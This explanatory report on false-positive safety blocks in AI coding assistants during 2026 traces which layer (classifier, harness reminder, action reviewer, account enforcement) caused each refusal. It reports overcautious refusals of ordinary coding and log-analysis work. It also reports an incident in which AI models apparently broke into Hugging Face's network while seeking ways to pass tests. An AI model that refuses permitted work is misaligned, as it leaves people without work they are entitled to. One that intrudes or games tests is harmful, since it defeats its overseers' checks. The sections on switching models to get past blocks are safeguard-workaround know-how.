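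Once Anthropic approves a user, access turns on automatically on individual and Team plans, but on its products for larger organisations an administrator has to switch it on. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that approval then applies only to the workspaces the administrator chooses, and that the default workspace isn't eligible. A company's Claude account and its Claude Console account count as separate organisations, so a developer whose employer got approval through one can still meet the ordinary safeguards when running Claude Code through the other.

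Daybreak is also off by default. In the Codex app, an approved user has to turn it on before making a request, and requests made without it get the standard safeguards.

Other failures are harder for users to fix. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing cyber access after renewing a subscription and being unable to restart verification. Another had passed the identity check but got a message that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user was stuck at the same stage, although a teammate had got through after a few tries. The user suspected a conflict with an earlier application made through the organisation route. Some participants had moved to Anthropic's programme, which one called "smooth and easy".

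OpenAI has admitted that, while correcting an error in its verification process, it removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of success. The company hasn't published how many people this affected, and forum threads overrepresent people who had problems. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a much better experience with Anthropic, in which someone who was blocked in the morning applied for access and was approved that afternoon.

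Both companies warn approved users to expect some classifier blocks and model refusals even when everything is set up correctly. Anthropic's September email asked users who suspected a false positive to check the organisation's ID and the type of work before reporting it through a form.

### A one-line fix in November

On 19 November 2026, a senior product engineer who blogs as techtipsy published *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a complaint about a security check of their own product. They had asked Claude Code for easy security improvements. According to the post, Claude Code found a simple oversight that took a one-line change to fix, but the safeguards stopped the work when techtipsy tried to go ahead with the fix.

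The post doesn't name the Claude model. The message offered a way to apply for an exemption, and techtipsy complains that Claude recommended an older model that still resisted such work. Both details suggest a request classifier with fallback, though the model itself could have refused.

If the description is complete, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, which count secure coding and patching as benign. But techtipsy may have wanted more than a patch. They finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) hosted in the EU, which first "proved that the issue is there" and then helped fix it. Proving that a flaw is real can mean exploiting it, and Anthropic lists exploit validation as work that may need approval. The post also describes adapting published attack code to test whether it works against techtipsy's services, which is even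 more clearly exploit validation.

techtipsy rejected the verification programme because of the wait, the passport check, the data retention and the chance of being turned down anyway. The wait may be shorter than the "multiple business days" in the post, since Anthropic aims to answer individuals within two days. The other objections are accurate for an individual applicant. Two days is also a long time for a change that takes a minute.

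Anthropic's rules did not forbid the work. Its usage policy of 12 November, which Cornelißen quotes, says that the section on cyber misuse doesn't prohibit security research, testing or tool development "conducted on systems you own or operate", and that being blocked is not in itself a violation. That should reassure honest users, because some Codex users lost their accounts after reverse engineering their own devices. But honest users can still be blocked, because the classifier can't check who owns the system.

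### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had entered its internal network, taken credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company urgently needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its team first sent the log to commercially hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

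The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Hugging Face didn't at first name the models that had refused its requests. Fortune (2026) reported that a second account, published later that month, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The Opus model must have been 4.8 or earlier, since Opus 5 didn't come out until 24 July. Fable 5 already had July's stricter classifier.

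It is less certain which layer stopped the requests. The first account describes blocks by the providers' guardrails, which suggests request classifiers. The second account's word "refused" is consistent with this, because Anthropic's API reports a classifier's block as a "refusal". Some of the failures could still have been refusals by the model itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the problem as guardrails treating reverse engineering an exploit like using it.

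Anthropic classified log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign in its July list, so most of these blocks were probably false positives. A log of a successful attack contains the same text as the attack, and Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin, which helps explain the blocks.

Anthropic's verification programme already existed, but a company that first applies during a break-in may not get an answer until after it has made the important decisions. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Approval in advance would have solved part of the problem, but the investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company.

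### Who bears the cost

"You know who don't need to ask for approval? Criminals," writes techtipsy, who argues that the blocks mainly affect people who follow the rules because attackers can use open-weight models without safeguards. The researcher Tim Becker made a similar argument in April. After the Hugging Face break-in, Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, contrasted an attacker that had no restrictions with investigators whose own tools blocked them, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

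The Hugging Face case supports only part of this. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, not a criminal using a downloaded one, and they were looking for ways to pass tests that the company was running on them (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). According to OpenAI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it hadn't yet released. The defenders did face an unfair contest, but the availability of open-weight models didn't cause it.

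A better example comes from a July report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026), an attacker tried Claude Code and Codex first, used them only for minor tasks, and ran the attacks with an open-weight DeepSeek model. This order suggests that the attacker preferred the guarded tools and that their safeguards made a difference, although the attacker did find an alternative, as the critics would predict. The safeguards don't always work. Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) reported that an unskilled attacker had used both assistants to breach 14 companies.

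The vendors' case depends on guarded models being more capable than the alternatives. Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as a way to give general users the vast majority of the model's abilities while withholding "Mythos-level capabilities" in hacking. If the safeguards force an attacker to use something weaker, they have some value even though the attack goes ahead.

How much access restrictions achieve depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, so the best open-weight models that month were roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in March or April. For advanced exploit development, this supports the vendors, because the newest closed models can do things that an attacker can't yet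 do with a downloaded model.

For simpler work, the evidence supports the critics. GLM could fix techtipsy's product and analyse Hugging Face's log, so blocking those tasks did not deny attackers any capability. Anthropic accepted the same principle in its July rules on vulnerability searches.

A lead of six or seven months is also temporary. It is valuable mainly because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but only if they can use the stronger models. Defenders who are blocked and turn to an open-weight model lose that lead. Those who fall back to Opus 4.8 may lose nearly as much, since it came out in the spring and is probably no better at security work than the best open-weight models are now. Quick, reliable verification is therefore more valuable to defenders than a paperwork process might seem, because they lose part of the lead each time an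 approval fails.

Some defenders can work around refusals more easily than others. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a small team could do the same, and another replied that four desktop AI machines would be enough. Renting a hosted open-weight model, as techtipsy did, is easier, but it takes time to find one and learn how far to trust it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to request subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee approval.

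Verification offers little to the developer of the office inventory. Anthropic's programme is for people who regularly do security work, and someone who adds a `last_seen` field to a record has none to describe. Even if Anthropic approved the application, the developer would have to hand over a passport because a classifier misjudged ordinary code.

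## Which cause explains which release

The right response to a false positive depends on which layer caused it. Updating Claude Code can remove a badly worded reminder, but it won't correct a request classifier on Anthropic's servers. Verification relaxes the classifiers but doesn't retrain the model. A few comparisons can usually narrow down the cause, although so much changed in April 2026 that some of that month's cases remain unresolved.

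### Five comparisons

If Claude Code won't add `last_seen` to the `Host` record, the developer can try the same model in another harness, or another model in Claude Code. They can also check whether the same setup handled the file last week, look up the stop reason, and repeat the request in a fresh session. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern of results.

| Cause | Same model, other harness | Same harness, other model | When it can start | Stop reason | Fresh session |
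|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness instruction | Goes away | May go away | Harness update | Normal | Comes back |
| Training | Persists | Goes away | New model | Normal | Usually persists |
| Request classifier | Usually persists | May go away | Any date | "refusal" | Goes away unless the flagged text reloads |
| Action reviewer | Goes away | Usually persists | Harness or server update | Normal, then a denied action | Persists |
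| Account enforcement | Persists | Persists | Any date | Error or account warning | Persists |

The best way to check whether the malware reminder causes a refusal is to change the harness, because Claude Code adds the reminder. Cursor has its own prompts, so the reminder can't explain the blocks there. A staff member wrote in another thread on Cursor's forum, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, that Anthropic's filters were producing "a lot of false positives on legit code".

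A refusal that first appears after a model switch may not come from the model itself, because a new model can come with stricter classifiers and different reminders. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, the first poster's project failed only after the switch from Opus 4.6. That switch may have changed the model, classifier and reminders all at once, although the error message points to the classifier.

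If an unchanged model starts refusing harmless code on a particular date, the cause is probably outside the model, since vendors don't normally retrain a model under the same version name. Fable 5 is the clearest example. The US government lifted export controls on the model on 30 June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, and it returned the next day with a new classifier. This comparison only works if the harness also stays the same. Claude Code normally updates itself, but on 23 April Anthropic added a setting that blocks all updates.

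The stop reason distinguishes blocks from refusals, and it has been easier to find since Claude Code 2.1.111. Anthropic says that version, released on 16 April, added an option to log complete API requests and responses, so the log should include the stop reason and any reminders the harness sent. The log would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because the API began to give a reason in those cases only after Anthropic made the safeguard visible, according to a statement Willison quotes.

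Starting a fresh session shows whether something in the conversation caused the failure. The security researchers in PiunikaWeb's report had to start one after a cyber block. The malware reminder also builds up during a session because a copy is added for every file the model reads, and rentierdigital describes subagents stopping at about the third or fourth read. A problem that appears only in long sessions could therefore come from the classifier or the reminder, but probably not from an account restriction.

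All these comparisons need repeating. If a request fails half the time in both the old and new setups, trying it once in each will give a failure in the old and a success in the new a quarter of the time. With five tries in each, the chance of five failures in the old and five successes in the new is about one in 1,000. Each try should also start in a new session, because the user in *Claude opus 4.7* found that a prompt failed more often with repetition.

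### Several changes in one week

Claude Code went through nine releases between 13 and 18 April. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with new cyber safeguards and with training meant to reduce its hacking skill. The same day, it added a limit on the length of the model's answers to Claude Code's system prompt. A refusal that first appeared on 17 April could have come from any of these changes, except perhaps the length limit.

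Some accounts overstate what Opus 4.7 introduced. The security blog jcmunera called it the first generally available Claude model with automated cyber safeguards, but PiunikaWeb had reported cyber blocks about ten days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes security controls introduced with Opus 4.6 in February, but these were meant to identify and respond to attackers, which doesn't necessarily involve blocking requests.

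Version 2.1.101, released on 10 April, also changed error messages to include the API's explanation of a refusal when one was available. Developers who had been getting a vague error might only then have learned that it concerned cybersecurity. That alone could have increased complaints about cyber blocks.

Anthropic had trouble telling the causes apart even with access to its own servers. The three faults behind Claude Code's declining quality started on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April and affected different groups of users, so they looked like one general decline. Two unrelated experiments made one of the faults hard to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

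Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and found that the length limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the drop was the same for both models, the problem was the text itself. The same test would work for the malware reminder. If the reminder caused refusals only in combination with Opus 4.7, removing it would have a large effect on that model and little on Opus 4.6.

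### The reminder before and after Opus 4.7

By January, the developer who filed issue 17601 had been getting about 314 malware reminders a day. The developer would not have kept using an assistant that refused to edit files that often, so the models of that winter must have mostly carried on working after receiving the reminder. Its text alone was therefore not enough to cause the refusals.

Opus 4.7 alone doesn't seem to have caused the refusals either, judging by Anthropic's test of the model without the reminder. They apparently required both the reminder's old text and a model that read it more literally.

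A rival explanation is that the important change was which models got the reminder. The 22 April fix for some subagents, listed in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, suggests this. There was an earlier fix in version 2.1.92, which most likely came out on 4 April, judging by the order of releases in Anthropic's changelog. If that fix covered only the models then in use, Opus 4.7 would have looked worse simply because it was the one still getting the reminder.

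In the Hacker News thread where cfcf14 described Opus 4.7's obsession with malware, another user said they had started to notice the same "malware paranoia" in Opus 4.6. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.6 had stopped getting the reminder altogether, but the user didn't give a date or version.

The best explanation is still an interaction between the text and the model, because even the rival account has to explain why earlier models handled the reminder all winter. It is less clear how much of April's sudden increase came from literal reading of the reminder and how much from the reminder reaching only some models. Piebald's archive tracks Claude Code's prompts across 157 versions, so it can show when the wording changed, but not which models received the prompts.

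### Issue 50162

Issue 50162 in Claude Code's bug tracker seems to describe the opposite case, in which the model stayed the same and something else changed. According to rentierdigital, a developer was using Opus 4.6, with explicit authorisation in its context, for a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its products. The work succeeded on 15 April but failed on 17 April. rentierdigital concludes that Anthropic had applied Opus 4.7's safeguards to Opus 4.6 as well.

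Issue 50162's number fits those dates. Issue 49363 concerns a version released on 16 April, so it was filed that day or later. Issue 50162 comes about 800 entries after it, and at April's rate of roughly 400 entries a day, that means it was filed on about 18 April or later. But rentierdigital's summary doesn't give the error message or the version of Claude Code, and it quotes no reply from Anthropic.

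A change in the harness is possible but doesn't fit well. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Code from 15 to 17 April, and the new length limit applied to Opus 4.6 too, so this developer's model probably did receive a different system prompt on the 17th. But a length limit is unlikely to make a model stop security research. The prompt's security instruction, as reproduced in *source dump of claude code*, has the model assist with authorised testing. A comment beside it also requires Anthropic's Safeguards team to review any change, which makes a casual edit less likely.

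The developer might also have been using a different model without realising it. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) describes a bug that reset the user's choice of model on restart if the project or the employer had specified another one. Anthropic fixed it on 22 April. Somebody who selected Opus 4.6 on 15 April could have been using Opus 4.7 two days later, but only if the project's settings specified the new model.

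A change to the classifiers fits better. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that these safeguards cover Opus and Sonnet models generally and block high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which is often part of a bug bounty. According to PiunikaWeb, Anthropic was still rolling out these protections in early April. They may have reached this developer's account in mid-April, either with Opus 4.7 or at the same time by coincidence.

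Advice from Cursor's staff counts against the idea that Opus 4.6 got all of Opus 4.7's safeguards. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a staff member suggested switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6, which would not have helped if both had the same filter. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic tightened the rules for exploit work on Opus 4.6 but applied the wider safety margin only to Opus 4.7. A bug-bounty hunter would then be blocked on both models, while someone making a web calculator would have trouble only with Opus 4.7.

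A server-side change is the most likely explanation, but the only evidence for it is one developer's experience, reported second-hand. A logged response with the stop reason "refusal" and the category `cyber` would show which layer was responsible. It wouldn't show that the block was a mistake, because Anthropic intended the classifiers to stop much of this work.

### The model's own explanation

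Developers often ask the assistant why it refused. The model generates its answer as new text from its context, and that answer can be plausible without giving the real cause. Its value as evidence depends on whether anyone can check it.

The subagent that cited "harness-level system reminders" gave a fairly useful answer, because people could check the program for such a reminder, and they found one. This confirms that the model had such an instruction, but not that the instruction caused the refusal.

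cfcf14's case is weaker, although they stressed that they had not hinted at malware before the model brought up its directives. Avoiding a leading question helps, but a context full of malware reminders is a hint in itself. Malware would be the obvious explanation to offer even if the model had failed the task for some other reason.

A model may also refuse without mentioning the cause. rentierdigital reports that the reminder came with an instruction never to mention it to the user, which would explain why some subagents referred only to vague system rules. The four sentences quoted on Hacker News contain no such instruction, so it may belong to another version or another reminder. Some developers obtained the reminder by getting subagents to recite their context, and a model can paraphrase when it recites, which could be why rentierdigital's wording differs from the Hacker News version.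 The text in the program itself is better evidence than a recitation.

When a classifier blocks a chat, the model's explanation is close to worthless because the model doesn't receive the classifier's reasoning. flyingpenguin's *Claude Opus 4.7 Chokes, Ignores Memory and Burns Tokens* describes a chat that stopped after the user uploaded an 1840 cartoon. The user switched to Sonnet and asked it to find out why Opus had paused. Sonnet could read the conversation and guess at what looked suspicious, but it had no record of the decision. Action reviewers, by contrast, pass their reason to the main model, which can repeat it.

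### Episodes from early 2025 to late 2026

The table applies these tests to the main episodes. The last column gives the confidence that the named layer caused the symptom, not how often it occurred.

| Date | Model and harness | Layer that changed | Typical symptom | Vendor confirmation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Model unknown; Claude Code 0.2.9 | System prompt | Curt refusals on suspicious-looking projects | None | Low |
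| By January 2026 | Models and version unknown; Claude Code | Reminder on file reads | Thousands of reminders, few known refusals | Later, in the Opus 4.8 system card | High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex; Codex | Classifiers with rerouting | GPT-5.2 takes over | Yes | High |
| By 6 April 2026 | Probably Opus 4.6; Claude Code | Request classifier | "Violative cyber content" error | In general terms | Fairly high |
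| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7; Cursor and others | Stricter request classifier | Usage policy error on ordinary code | New safeguards, yes; false positives, by Cursor | High |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7; Claude Code 2.1.111 | New model combined with old reminder | Subagents refuse to edit | Partial | Fairly high |
| 17 April 2026 | Opus 4.6; Claude Code, version unknown | Probably request classifier | Authorised bug-bounty work fails | None known | Moderate |
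| 22 April 2026 | Mixed models; Claude Code 2.1.117 | Reminder | False malware warnings stop in some subagents | Yes | High |
| Before 9 June 2026 | All models in Claude Code | Reminder removed | Refusals that cite it should stop | Yes | High |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5; Claude Code 2.1.170 | Classifier with wider safety margin | Opus 4.8 takes over | Yes | High |
| 1 July 2026 | Fable 5; any harness | New classifier | More false positives in routine coding | Yes | High |
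| 9–13 July 2026 | Codex 0.144.0 | Action reviewer's instructions | Routine actions denied | Regression, yes; symptoms, no | Fairly high |
| By 14 August 2026 | Cyber models; Codex 0.146.1 | Approval defaults | High-risk operations denied | Reported by Vaughan | Moderate |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5; any harness | Wider safety margin | Blocks on work that Opus 5 allowed | Yes | High |
| October 2026 | Models unknown; Codex | Account enforcement | Bans after reverse engineering | Partial | Moderate |
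| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2; any harness | Retuned classifier | About 60% fewer cyber blocks | Yes | Fairly high |
| 19 November 2026 | Claude model unknown; Claude Code | Probably request classifier | One-line security fix stopped | None | Low |

Opus 4.8, the first model released without the reminder, was already the fallback when Fable 5 came out, so the removal happened before 9 June, about two weeks earlier than Piebald's lists alone can show. The reminder therefore can't have caused any refusal since then in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code.

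The August change to Codex came from the harness, not from a stricter model. According to Vaughan (2026), version 0.146.1 refuses high-risk operations by the specialised cyber models unless the user's approval policy explicitly permits them, even when automatic approval is on.

New harness features also kept arriving alongside new models. claude-news' *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) dates Claude Code's support for Fable 5 to 9 June, and the next day's release let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. A large job that began to fail that week might have hit the new classifiers, or its instructions might have lost important context as they passed from one subagent to the next. A fallback notice or a stop reason would distinguish the two causes.

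Something similar happened in the autumn. On 30 October, Anthropic changed Claude Code to send some flagged requests to another model instead of blocking them. From 6 November, when safeguards stopped a subagent, Claude Code instructed the main model to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user, rather than do the work itself as before. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with its retuned classifier. A developer who was blocked less often that month might credit the new classifier for an improvement that came partly from the changes to Claude Code.
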